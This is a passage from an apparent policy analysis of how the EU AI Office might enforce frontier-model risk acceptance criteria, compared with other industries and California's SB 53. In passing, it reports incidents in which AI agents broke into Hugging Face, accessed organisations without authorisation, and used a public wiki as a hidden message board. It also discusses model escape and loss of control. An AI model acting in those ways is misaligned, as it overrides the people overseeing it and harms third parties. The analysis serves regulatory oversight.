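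The provider's one decent reply is that its criteria were stricter than the law requires. A company that tolerates almost no risk and slightly exceeds its limit may still be safer than one that stays within a generous limit. If the AI Office brought cases only against companies that exceeded their own limits, it would give companies a reason to write lenient or vague criteria. The Office therefore has a strong reason to challenge lax criteria as well, even though this is difficult.

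#### Setting them too low

Without a public level, the Office has nothing to compare the provider's figure with. A court would want to know why a tier that starts at 90% is unlawful and one that starts at 50% isn't. EU courts normally give the Commission some latitude on complex technical questions, but they still check that its evidence is accurate and supports its conclusion.

The Office would have several arguments:

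- **The provider's own evidence.** If the provider's scenarios show serious attacks by a model that succeeds at 60% of the tasks, a tier that begins at 90% doesn't do its job. The Office could also use Article 92 to test the model and produce evidence of its own.
- **Other providers' criteria.** The AI Office can read every Signatory's full Framework, which none of the Signatories can. If most of them demand extra safeguards from about 50%, a company that waits until 90% has some explaining to do.
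- **Inconsistency.** A provider's tiers may not match the harms it says it covers, as with OpenAI's cyber tiers and its $1 billion threshold. The Office could ask for the missing reasoning.
- **Gaps.** A Framework with no tier for harmful manipulation, or with no tier above the provider's latest model, departs from the wording of Measure 4.1. The Office wouldn't need to discuss the level at all.

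Comparing a provider with its competitors looks like the most promising check, but Article 78's confidentiality rules make it difficult. A company facing a fine has a right to see the evidence against it, which here would include its rivals' confidential thresholds. The Office could perhaps describe these as an anonymous range, but with so few companies at the frontier, it wouldn't be hard to guess which threshold belonged to whom. Comparison also reveals only outliers, so it wouldn't show a problem if every provider accepted too much risk.

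The Office can easily prove that a gap exists, but a provider can fill it without much changing. For example, a provider that lacks a manipulation tier can add a very lenient one, and the Office then has to argue again about how strict the tier should be.

The Commission could avoid some of this argument by starting from the risk a model poses. If an evaluation under Article 92 raised serious and substantiated concern, Article 93 would allow the Commission to require more safeguards, whatever the provider's criteria were. The Commission would still have to decide how much concern counts as serious, but it could base that judgment on one model's test results.

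### The Commission's reading of the Code

Guidance on what the Code means would make either challenge easier. On 28 October 2026 the European Commission's digital department, which includes the AI Office, published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a legal analysis of the Code's Commitment 8. The analysis deals with who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk.

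Measure 8.1 requires a provider to allocate four responsibilities: overseeing the risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the people who manage them, and providing assurance that the process works. Measure 8.2 requires it to give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. Measure 8.3 requires it to promote a healthy risk culture. These rules help prevent the people who want to launch a product from being the only ones who judge whether its risks are acceptable.

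The analysis interprets the commitment by its ordinary wording, its place among related laws and its purpose. It also draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with recommendations and a checklist for Measure 8.1. The same methods would only partly help with Commitment 4, because neither the word "acceptable", nor Article 9 of the Act, nor the Code's purpose specifies how much risk is acceptable.

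The analysis uses two principles of EU law. *Effet utile* favours the reading that gives a rule practical effect, so it would count against a circular test. Proportionality, by contrast, limits how much a rule may burden companies relative to what it achieves, so a provider would certainly cite it against a very strict level.

A checklist for Measure 4.1 could also draw on aviation and nuclear power, where regulators have long experience of explaining why a given risk is tolerable. Providers could be asked to explain their own judgments in similar detail, including what harm they expect at each tier, who bears it and what further safeguards would cost. The AI Office could then challenge specific answers, even without a common limit on risk.

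Anything firmer would probably require a change to the Code itself. Under Article 56(8) of the Act, the AI Office is to encourage and facilitate reviews of codes of practice. A revised Measure 4.1 could define "acceptable" or bring back the second draft's common scale. But companies would have to agree to the new text, and those that disliked it could leave the Code and try to show compliance some other way.

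### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers that week, so the date of 29 August given in some accounts can't be right. The Commission confirmed the requests at a press briefing on 1 September, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026).

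The requests covered two subjects. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright, including companies that had not published the required summary of their training data. Separately, providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know about:

- cybersecurity and physical protection, to stop "humans or AI" from stealing a model;
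- how much access companies give to external evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

The acceptance criteria are not among these subjects. Starting with these subjects is sensible, because the Office can much more easily check whether a provider gave evaluators access than whether it tolerates too much risk. The answers also matter for the acceptance test. For example, if evaluators had only a few days with a model, the provider should have used a wider safety margin.

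The AI Office headed its letters "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company can leave a simple request unanswered without a penalty, and the Commission must issue a formal decision to compel a reply. A misleading answer, however, can lead to a fine. The AI Office seems to work similarly. Euractiv reports that if a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, more bluntly describes refusal itself as a ground for a fine.

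The Office has also opened three channels for information that providers might not volunteer. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes them. Anyone can file a complaint about a suspected breach within the Office's authority. Companies that build products on a model can report shortcomings in its provider's documentation, copyright policy or cybersecurity. People who work with AI providers can use a confidential whistleblower tool.

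The whistleblower tool could help the Office most in enforcing acceptance criteria, because employees would know things that a Model Report may omit. The report includes the margin the provider chose, but it may not show that the safety team recommended one twice as large, or that someone moved a threshold the week before release.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission approached OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies at the centre of the summer's incidents, more slowly. According to the Agence Europe report that Cornelißen cites, it had aimed its August requests mainly at companies with which it had no informal contact. In September it would not confirm whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received a request. By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both.

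In October, Virkkunen said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both received requests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the requests to the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and to unauthorised access to three organisations by an Anthropic model. The AI Office had first looked at documents the companies disclosed voluntarily and found them insufficient, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

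The AI Office could open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December, though the decision might slip into January, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December relayed by Faisal (2026) in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission was still assessing the companies' replies on 6 December, judging by the title of Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

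#### Does the Act cover testing?

Both incidents happened during tests, which the exemption in Article 2(8) may cover. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such activity. An anonymous Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the rules during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

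The comparison makes sense as policy, because it would be odd for a company to have duties towards people harmed by a model it sells but none towards people harmed by a more dangerous model it let escape. It works less well as an interpretation of the Act, because the exemption depends on whether the company has placed the model on the market, and a company that lets a model escape has not sold it.

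In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning. She argues that the Act may still cover models a company never releases if the company uses them internally. This matters because, as she notes, OpenAI's own technical report showed that the model with the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face incident was a research model the company used only internally.

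The outcome will determine how much of the acceptance test the Commission can enforce. Measure 4.2 also covers development and internal use, but a voluntary commitment cannot give the Commission powers it lacks under the Act. If Scannell is right, the AI Office can enforce this commitment only once the model is on the market. Under the Commission's own theory, the Office can also act after an escape, which is late for a risk such as loss of control. Andrš's reading would allow the Office to act before anything went wrong.

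OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, when OpenAI's duties already applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines. OpenAI could argue that a fine for what it did before 2 August would be retroactive, but that argument would not cover anything it failed to do from that date on.

### Who tests the models

The AI Office cannot examine every model in depth, so it depends heavily on the outside evaluators that the Code requires. It is now working out what makes them qualified and independent. At a workshop on 15 July 2026, it presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposed system for scoring evaluators. Evaluators would need expertise in the risk they assess and would have to be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published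 on 21 October, reports that participants liked the proposal but had questions about how to score independence.

Evaluators struggle to be independent because the provider usually chooses them and controls their access. An evaluator that depends on one large customer has an obvious reason to soften its criticism.

The Office is also exploring embedded evaluation, in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a company's models, systems, staff and documents over a long period. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, dated 27 November, invites experts to an online workshop on the idea in January 2027. Topics include access to internal models and incident records, what evaluators may publish, when a company may delay or redact their reports, and whether a regulator such as the AI Office should grade them.

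Embedded evaluators could see how a company reaches its decision, which a finished Model Report can only describe. They might notice, for example, that a team had calculated the margin in three ways and kept the smallest result. But evaluators who work alongside a company's staff for a year may come to share their outlook. The call for participants mentions rotation and cooling-off periods as possible safeguards.

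Hungary has proposed placing EU teams inside the labs. The teams would answer to a public authority, so companies would not be choosing their own examiners. The EU would have to find people with the right skills and pay them enough to stay, and a lab in California might not let them in unless its access to the EU market depended on it.

### Criticism of the Office's pace

Brando Benifei, the Parliament's negotiator on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from "a company blog post". According to 高's article, he called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. Euractiv has reported that OpenAI did notify the EU of the break-in under the Act, so his complaint is partly about the timing of that notice.

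There is a similar doubt about a later case, in which OpenAI's agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board. Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had filed an incident report but would not say when the report had arrived. According to The Next Web, which Cornelißen cites, OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks before the company publicly confirmed it.

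The AI Act's scientific panel has given the Commission more reason to hurry. According to Bot Mutiny, the panel's experts told Virkkunen in October that leading labs were investing in ever more powerful models despite inadequate cybersecurity and safety practices, and that many incidents might be going unreported. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement.

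By 6 December, about fifteen weeks after the first requests, the Commission had not opened a formal case. In that time OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, shelved its successor and released the model after that. The Commission has to give companies time to reply and a fair hearing, so it will probably never keep up with releases this frequent. The delay is easier to excuse in a first case than it would be in a second, because the Commission was also setting up much of what it needed, including the scoring of evaluators and a lead scientific adviser to support its own testing.

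## The dispute over who should set the level of risk

The AI Office can ask a provider why it accepts a certain amount of risk, but it has no public figure to compare the answer with. Critics see this as the main defect of letting providers decide how much risk is acceptable, while defenders think any public figure would be worse than none. Providers alone now estimate how large a risk is and decide how much of it other people should have to bear. Both sides tend to treat these two tasks as one, but the arguments for delegation are much better for the first than for the second.

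### The case for letting providers decide

Providers know their models best, since they have the training records, the unreleased versions and the staff who built them. Even Carey, a critic of the arrangement, concedes that relying on this expertise looks reasonable on the surface. But the expertise only helps with estimating the risk. A drug company also knows more about its new drug than any regulator does, but in the EU the Commission decides whether the side effects are tolerable, on the advice of the European Medicines Agency.

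A better argument is that nobody can estimate these risks well enough for a number to mean much. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, and they note that there is no relevant historical data on loss of control. If a provider's experts put the yearly chance of a catastrophe somewhere between one in a million and one in 1,000, a legal limit of one in 10,000 doesn't by itself determine whether the risk is acceptable.

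But a provider that sets its own limit faces the same range, and someone still has to decide which part of it must be below the limit. This model stays off the market if the top must be, but can go on sale if only the middle must be (about one in 30,000 on a logarithmic scale). Under Measure 4.1, the provider also makes this choice when it sets its safety margin. Uncertainty is therefore a reason to be careful with numbers, but it doesn't justify giving the choice to the company that profits from the release.

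Defenders also argue that a fixed level would soon be out of date. Carey gives an example that seems to support them, in which a precise rule wrote a mistake into law. The EU once regulated the mesh size of fishing nets so that small fish could escape, because scientists thought this would protect stocks. Experts later questioned the policy because taking the large fish removed those most likely to breed large offspring.

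However, the mesh rule regulated a means of preventing overfishing, and a limit on overfishing itself would have remained valid when the science changed. Similarly, METR's cyber tier, defined by success at eight-hour hacking tasks, was out of date within about a year. A limit on the yearly chance of a deadly attack wouldn't date in the same way, because the risk of death that people will accept doesn't rise when models improve. The method for working out whether a model meets the limit does date, but regulators can update it separately. In the statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the Code's chairs recommended regular reviews, for instance every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases.

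CSET argues that criteria written in advance are harder to loosen at release. This advantage comes from fixing the criteria early, whoever writes them. A public limit would be even harder to loosen, since a provider can revise its own Framework but not the law. CSET also found that companies had almost universally left acceptable risk undefined before the Code, and noted how easily commercial interests could get in the way of caution.

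The defenders' most underrated argument is probably that a legal maximum can become a target. A company that now tolerates a one-in-100,000 risk might accept one in 10,000 if the law allowed it, and then cite the law when something went wrong. Industries with numerical limits have faced this problem.

### Numerical limits in other industries

| Field | Figure | Who set it | Data behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
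| US aviation | A failure that would prevent safe flight and landing: at most one in a billion per flight-hour | Federal Aviation Administration | Accident records and tests of components |
| US nuclear power | Damage to the reactor core: one in 10,000 per reactor-year, as a benchmark | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Failure records for pumps, valves and power supplies, combined in models |
| UK nuclear power | Risk of death: unacceptable above one in 10,000 a year, broadly acceptable below one in a million | Office for Nuclear Regulation | Similar models, plus estimates of how radiation spreads |
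| UK industry generally | Yearly risk of death for one person: intolerable above one in 1,000 for workers and one in 10,000 for the public; broadly acceptable below one in a million | Health and Safety Executive | Statistics on deaths at work and in everyday life |

Ziosi and colleagues cite the aviation and UK nuclear figures to show how harm-based criteria differ from the capability thresholds that AI companies use.

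European guidance on aircraft certification traces the one-in-a-billion figure to a real accident rate. Historically, serious accidents with operational or airframe causes happened about once per million flight-hours. Failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. The regulators arbitrarily assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided that rate equally among them, which gives 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour for each.

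Nuclear regulators had far fewer accidents to learn from, so they estimated the risk from the failure rates of individual components. If a main pump fails once in 100 years and its backup fails to start once in 1,000 attempts, both fail together about once in 100,000 years, provided the failures are independent. They may instead share a cause, as at Fukushima in 2011, where an earthquake cut off the main power supply and the tsunami it caused flooded the backup generators. Accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima have ruined five reactor cores in roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, or one per 4,000 reactor-years. That is two and a half times the US benchmark, though older designs explain some of the gap.

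Frontier AI looks more like nuclear power than aviation, because it has no record of catastrophes but plenty of data on its parts, such as how often a filter stops a dangerous request. These data are less stable than a pump's failure rate, because attackers learn. A filter that stops 98% of attempts in May may stop far fewer in June, after someone posts a way around it.

Regulators also had to justify choosing one level over another, and they mostly did so by comparing risks. The UK's limit for workers was about the highest risk that any substantial group of workers ordinarily accepted. The US nuclear regulator's safety goal is that a plant should increase its neighbours' ordinary risk of dying in an accident by no more than a thousandth. Regulators didn't derive these levels from science alone, but they published them with their reasons, so people could object.

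#### Would such limits work for AI?

Limits on individual risk don't suit systemic risks. Suppose a model creates a one-in-100,000 chance each year of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of the EU's population, about 45 million people. Hardly anyone would call that risk broadly acceptable, yet each person's yearly risk of death from it is one in a million, which is at the edge of what the UK classes as broadly acceptable.

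The UK's Health and Safety Executive has a separate criterion for large accidents. It treats the risk from a single industrial site as intolerable if the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people exceeds one in 5,000 a year. It based this on what people had been prepared to tolerate around the refineries and gas stores of Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary. OpenAI's EU summary uses almost the same threshold, covering incidents with more than 50 deaths, but gives no frequency, so the public cannot tell from it how much risk the company accepts.

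Cyber offence is the best candidate for a first numerical risk level. Researchers have already applied a method described by Ziosi and colleagues to nine cybersecurity risk models. They choose representative attacks, split each into steps, estimate what happens without AI, use test scores to estimate how much AI helps at each step, and combine the results.

Here is a much simplified example with invented figures. Criminals make 1,000 ransomware attempts a year against small firms, 2% succeed, and each success costs €5 million, so the yearly damage is €100 million. A new model doubles the attempts and raises the success rate to 3%. This adds €200 million, bringing the damage to 2,000 × 0.03 × €5 million = €300 million. If the true success rate with the model could be anywhere from 2.5% to 4%, the added damage is between €150 million and €300 million. That estimate is too rough to enforce a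 limit of €200 million on added damage, but easily good enough to enforce a limit of €1 billion. A numerical limit can therefore be useful even when estimates are imprecise, as long as most cases don't fall close to it.

No comparable method exists for loss of control, where a number today would mostly record the opinions of whichever experts the provider asked.

A public limit also does little good if the company alone measures the risk. Before the two 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, Boeing had classed a malfunction of the flight-control software involved as less than catastrophic. The one-in-a-billion limit on catastrophic failures therefore never applied to it. An AI provider could similarly keep its estimate under a legal limit by leaving out the worst scenarios.

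### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law takes a middle course between setting a fixed numerical limit on risk and letting companies choose their own. A company must reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Since a 1949 coal mine case, this has meant that the company must adopt a safeguard unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

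Regulators combine this duty with two public limits, which creates three bands. Above the upper limit, the activity must stop in all but exceptional cases, whatever its benefits. Below the lower limit, the regulator normally asks for nothing more. Between the limits, the company may continue if it can show that it has done everything reasonably practicable to reduce the risk.

Suppose regulators value preventing one death at €3 million and treat a cost as grossly disproportionate once it exceeds ten times the benefit (both figures are invented). A safeguard that costs €20 million a year and is expected to prevent one death a year costs nearly seven times its benefit. It would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but ALARP would still require it. If the safeguard cost €60 million a year, or twenty times its benefit, the company could decline to adopt it.

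This keeps the maximum from becoming a target, because a company just under the upper limit still has to keep reducing its risk. By contrast, Measure 4.2 of the Code lets a provider proceed once it finds its risks acceptable, even if another cheap safeguard would halve them.

ALARP would be harder to apply to AI than to a coal mine. Ziosi and colleagues note that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety-critical decisions when uncertainty is high, and to harms that nobody can quantify. A provider would also want to count lost revenue as a cost. Delaying a successful model by three months could cost billions, so almost any delay might look disproportionate.

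The upper limit on risk matters most because, without one, a company could justify a very large risk by showing that further safeguards are expensive. A revised Code could easily require providers to keep reducing risks they already consider acceptable, but ALARP works as a compromise only if someone other than the provider decides where intolerable risk begins.

### Evidence that cannot be compared

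Many complaints about the Code have little to do with who sets the level of risk. For example, *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026 by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, objects that providers' evaluations of biological risk are hard to compare because they use different methods, baselines and reporting formats.

The choice of baseline alone can change how dangerous a model appears. For example, 10% of novices might complete a laboratory task using the internet, 25% with a company's previous model, and 30% with its new one. The new model would triple the success rate compared with the internet, but add 5 percentage points compared with the previous model. If two companies had these same results but reported them against different baselines, a regulator might think that one model was much more dangerous than the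 other.

GovAI makes nine recommendations and gives priority to five areas:

- evaluating "trusted access" programmes, in which vetted users get a model on different terms from the general public;
- procedures for monitoring a model after release, escalating worrying findings and reporting incidents;
- reporting how well safeguards withstand attempts at biological misuse;
- linking each capability threshold to a named response;
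- reporting in a standard format how much a model helps with biological tasks.

The fourth would improve the acceptance criteria most. A Framework that specifies only "suitable safeguards" at a given tier leaves the decision for later, whereas one that names the response gives the AI Office something to check.

Safeguards have the same problem as capabilities. In June 2026, GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* found no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work, compare them across models, or decide how much stronger they should become as capabilities grow.

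A standard reporting format doesn't require a single test, which providers could oppose on the grounds that their models and products differ and that everyone would train for it. If both companies in the example had reported all three success rates, the regulator could have made either comparison.

None of GovAI's five priorities requires a public authority to decide how much biological risk is tolerable. GovAI says some of the recommendations depend on new guidance or a revised Code. Guidance may be quicker, because the European Commission has already published a detailed interpretation of the Code's rules on who is responsible for risk without amending them.

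### Value judgments that look technical

A common format would still not reveal every choice behind a result. Martino Lena argues that providers make dozens of value judgments that outsiders mistake for technical details, such as OpenAI's decision to count Astra's refusals as successes in capability tests.

The way a tester counts refusals can determine which risk tier a model falls into. Suppose a model is given 100 tasks, solves 40, refuses 20 and fails 40. It scores 60% if refusals count as successes, 50% if they are left out (40 of 80), and 40% if they count as failures. If a tier begins at 55%, the model reaches it only under the first method. No experiment can show which method is right, because the answer depends on whether it is worse to overestimate a model's danger or to underestimate it.

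Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy, owned by the regulator, of the points in a model's lifecycle where providers cannot avoid such judgments. It could follow the stages of the Code, from identifying risks to monitoring a model after release. For each point, the provider would state what it decided and on what principle. The AI Office could then see which positions most providers share and challenge companies that consistently depart from them. She suggests including the taxonomy in the next revision of the Code, and thinks the Office could build a first version from public documents.

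She doesn't want the regulator to set fixed safety standards because she considers this too optimistic given how fast the technology is developing. This makes the proposal practical but limits what it can achieve. A company could disclose that it prefers to risk underestimating its models, give a well-worded reason and proceed, and the Office would have a clear record of the choice but no rule against it.

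Lawyers could also write the same cautious paragraph under every heading. The taxonomy would work better if providers had to state the effect of each choice as well as the reason for it. In the example above, the provider would have to report all three scores, which would take a few minutes and show whether the choice had decided the tier.

### Adding up the risks

Measure 4.1 calls for a judgment on whether a model's overall risk is acceptable, but companies' frameworks mostly treat each risk separately. Ziosi and colleagues find that the criteria for accepting overall risk are often missing or implicit.

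Companies in older industries can combine their risks by taking a weighted sum or by modelling how one risk makes another worse. Some standards also allow a company to accept a higher risk in one place if it has reduced risk by at least as much elsewhere. None of these methods transfers easily to AI, because a provider would have to measure deaths from a pathogen, money lost to hackers and damage to public trust on one scale.

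Ziosi and colleagues leave open whether a single unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. The Code settles this by requiring each risk to be acceptable, as well as the total. A provider therefore can't offset an unacceptable cyber risk by taking extra precautions against biological risk. A revised Code could also require every provider to state how it combines its individual risks into a total, even if only qualitatively.

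When each provider sets its own acceptable level of risk, the total across companies is hard to control. Suppose ten providers each decide that a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of catastrophe is acceptable. If the risks are independent, the public faces a chance of about 1% a year, a level that none of the ten chose or had to justify. Aviation regulators avoided this problem within each aircraft by setting a total risk for all its systems and dividing it among the possible failures. Individual AI providers can't do the same, because none of them controls the total or has the authority to assign shares to its rivals. Better disclosure would make the problem easier to see but wouldn't solve it, because the problem comes from delegating the decision to providers.

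### The constitutional objection

EU law may also restrict who can set the level of risk. In *Systemic Risk Management and the Constitutional Limits of Delegating Political Discretion*, Palumbo (2025) argues that the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, let private companies and the Commission make decisions that the EU treaties reserve for the legislature.

The argument begins with *Meroni v High Authority*, a 1958 case in which a steel company challenged charges set by private bodies to which a European authority had delegated powers. The Court of Justice held that an authority may delegate clearly defined executive powers, whose use a court can review against objective criteria, but not wide discretion to weigh competing aims, because the delegate's choices would then replace the authority's. The court applied similar reasoning to an EU financial regulator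 in 2014. Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the legislature can let the Commission supplement a law only on "non-essential" points.

From these cases, Palumbo draws three signs that a choice is political:

- it is closely tied to an essential objective of the policy;
- it requires someone to weigh conflicting interests on which people reasonably disagree;
- it belongs to a category that the court has reserved for legislators, such as serious interference with fundamental rights.

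Palumbo concludes that systemic risk management involves such choices, and that delegating them is incompatible with the treaties.

#### Applied to Measure 4.1

Palumbo's argument concerns the two laws in general, but it applies fairly well to the acceptance criteria. Deciding how much catastrophic risk to tolerate is close to the whole purpose of the rules on these models. A provider has to weigh the benefits of its model against danger to people who may never use it. A court would have no objective criterion for reviewing the result, since neither the Code nor the Act defines "acceptable" for these models.

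The third sign is less clear. Palumbo's best examples come from online platforms, which may restrict users' freedom of expression by removing lawful posts to reduce a systemic risk. An AI provider's safeguards, such as monitoring accounts or refusing to supply information, can also affect rights. But Palumbo presents this as a possibility under the AI Act, and the interference would usually be milder than deleting a user's post.

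#### The best answer

The private bodies in *Meroni* exercised public power over other companies, whereas an AI provider that writes acceptance criteria makes decisions about its own product, which it could have released without any criteria before the Act. On this view, the legislature has restricted a freedom that companies already had and left them some of it, as it does when it requires manufacturers to sell only safe products, and has not delegated any power. The Code is also voluntary, and the Commission and the courts can still find that a provider has breached Article 55.

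Palumbo anticipates part of this answer, acknowledging that the Court of Justice has accepted open-ended rules that leave companies to choose their methods. But Palumbo objects that providers also choose which interests to protect and how far, and that terms such as "proportionate" are flexible enough to fit whatever the provider thinks of the risk. Palumbo adds that review by the Commission doesn't solve this problem, because the Commission isn't the legislature.

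The answer seems more likely than the objection to prevail in court. The Court of Justice has never ruled on political discretion in risk-based regulation, as Palumbo notes, and it would have to extend *Meroni* a long way to cover a company's decision about its own product. The objection could also backfire if it succeeded. The party most likely to raise it is a provider contesting a fine, and if that provider persuaded the court that Article 55 was unlawful, there would be no binding duty to mitigate systemic risk at all.

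The objection is much harder to dismiss as an argument about democracy. People who bear a risk of mass death have a claim to a say in how large it may be, whether or not lawyers call the present arrangement a delegation. Carey makes the related complaint that the companies which create the risk also help define their own obligations. In Carey's view the Act "institutionalises" uncertainty, because it makes what nobody knows about these models a lasting feature of the law and defers the real decisions. A public limit would remove some of the legal uncertainty, since companies and citizens would know what the law tolerates, but it wouldn't remove the scientific uncertainty that Carey describes.

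Palumbo's reasoning also counts against the most obvious remedy, which is to have the AI Office set the tolerable level of risk through guidance or independent experts set it in a revised Code. If that level is a political choice, only the European Parliament and the member states' governments, legislating together, could properly set it.

The legislators wrote the 10^25 computing threshold into the Act and let the Commission adjust it as technology changes. They could treat risk the same way, by setting an upper limit on the risk of one kind of catastrophe in Article 55 and letting the Commission decide how to measure it.

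## Use of the same approach outside the European Union

California and New York, which have passed the main American laws on frontier AI, have not set an upper limit on risk either, and they let developers write their own thresholds. Beyond documentation, the EU approach includes Signatories' promise not to proceed if a model fails their criteria, and a supervisor that can take the model off the market. Many governments now ask for risk assessments or safety documents, but very few have adopted such a promise or created such a supervisor.

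### A shared origin in company policies

The Code and the American laws both drew on what companies were already doing, so their similarities don't show that other governments copied the Code. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), several AI companies began publishing safety policies in September 2023. Sixteen companies agreed to publish them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a policy.

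In Seoul, the companies promised to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The Code's duty not to proceed began as this earlier, voluntary pledge.

The findings in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) describe company frameworks as an existing "industry best practice" that some developers follow inconsistently. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that in American states, modest bills, which mirrored industry practice, became law, while the most demanding ones failed. One of these, California's earlier SB 1047, would have barred developers from releasing a model if it created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor vetoed it in 2024.

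### California's SB 53

| | EU: AI Act and Code | California: SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Presumed above 10^25 operations of training | Above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only to developers with revenue over $500 million |
| Who sets the thresholds | The provider, which justifies them to the AI Office | The developer |
| Size of harm | No fixed minimum | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident |
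| If the risk is unacceptable | The Signatory must not proceed | No rule, unless the developer's own framework contains one |
| What the government receives | The full Framework and Model Report | Incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use |
| What the public receives | Summaries, where necessary | The framework and a summary of each new model's risk assessment, with redactions |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; the Commission can also withdraw a model | $1 million per violation |

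#### The definition of catastrophic risk

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to harm of the size shown in the table. The model must do so in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
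- by evading the control of its developer or user.

These figures specify how bad the harm must be but not how likely. Suppose one developer estimates the yearly chance of an incident that kills 60 people as one in 50, and another estimates it as one in 50,000. The law doesn't specify whether either may release its model.

The same figures appear in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which covers both laws, so California's definition probably shaped a document that OpenAI also uses to comply with the Code.

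California's definition is narrower than the Code's on cyber offence. If a criminal gang directs a model during an attack on a hospital, the attack may not count because people are supervising the model. A thousand ransomware attacks that each cause $2 million of damage would total $2 billion, but no single incident would reach the threshold. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) shows that California's list also omits harmful manipulation, one of the Code's four specified risks.

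The definition is also stricter about publicly available information. It excludes information that is available in similar form, but only if the source is not a foundation model (the broad class that includes general-purpose models). A developer can therefore argue that its model's output is already in a textbook, but not that a rival's chatbot provides it. This rules out one version of the marginal-risk argument in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and the Code has no equally explicit rule.

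#### Release decisions

Under SB 53, a large developer must describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to deploy a model. It doesn't have to specify a result that would make it hold the model back.

However, Kodama and Chen explain that the commitments in a developer's framework are legally binding, so a developer that does include such a rule must follow it. Suppose a company promises not to release a model until its filters stop 95% of misuse attempts, then releases it when they stop only 90%. California could fine the company for breaking that promise. In the EU, the Commission would also have to show a breach of Article 55.

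This makes a Californian company's promises unusually enforceable, but it also gives the company's lawyers a good reason to keep them vague. The AI Office can challenge criteria that are too lax, whereas California's Attorney General has no clear basis for doing so. A developer can also change its framework and has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so it could apparently loosen a threshold and release a model before justifying the change.

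SB 53 is clearer than the AI Act about models that a company uses only internally. The framework must cover catastrophic risk from internal use, and the developer must normally send a summary of its assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months. Lawyers still disagree about how far the AI Act covers such models.

#### Oversight and penalties

California's law requires developers to tell the public more than the Code does, but the government less. A developer must publish its framework and, by the time it deploys a new model, a summary of the risk assessment and the role of outside evaluators. It may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details, but must describe what it has removed and why, as far as it safely can.

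No authority in California routinely receives the unredacted framework or the full reasoning behind a release. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will therefore depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. This seems broadly right, although the published summaries should also help outsiders notice when a company breaks its own rules.

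For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine for one violation of California's SB 53 is $1 million, or 0.005% of turnover. The EU's maximum would be $600 million, so California would have to prove 600 violations to match it. SB 53 also doesn't give the state the power to withdraw a model.

#### One template for both laws

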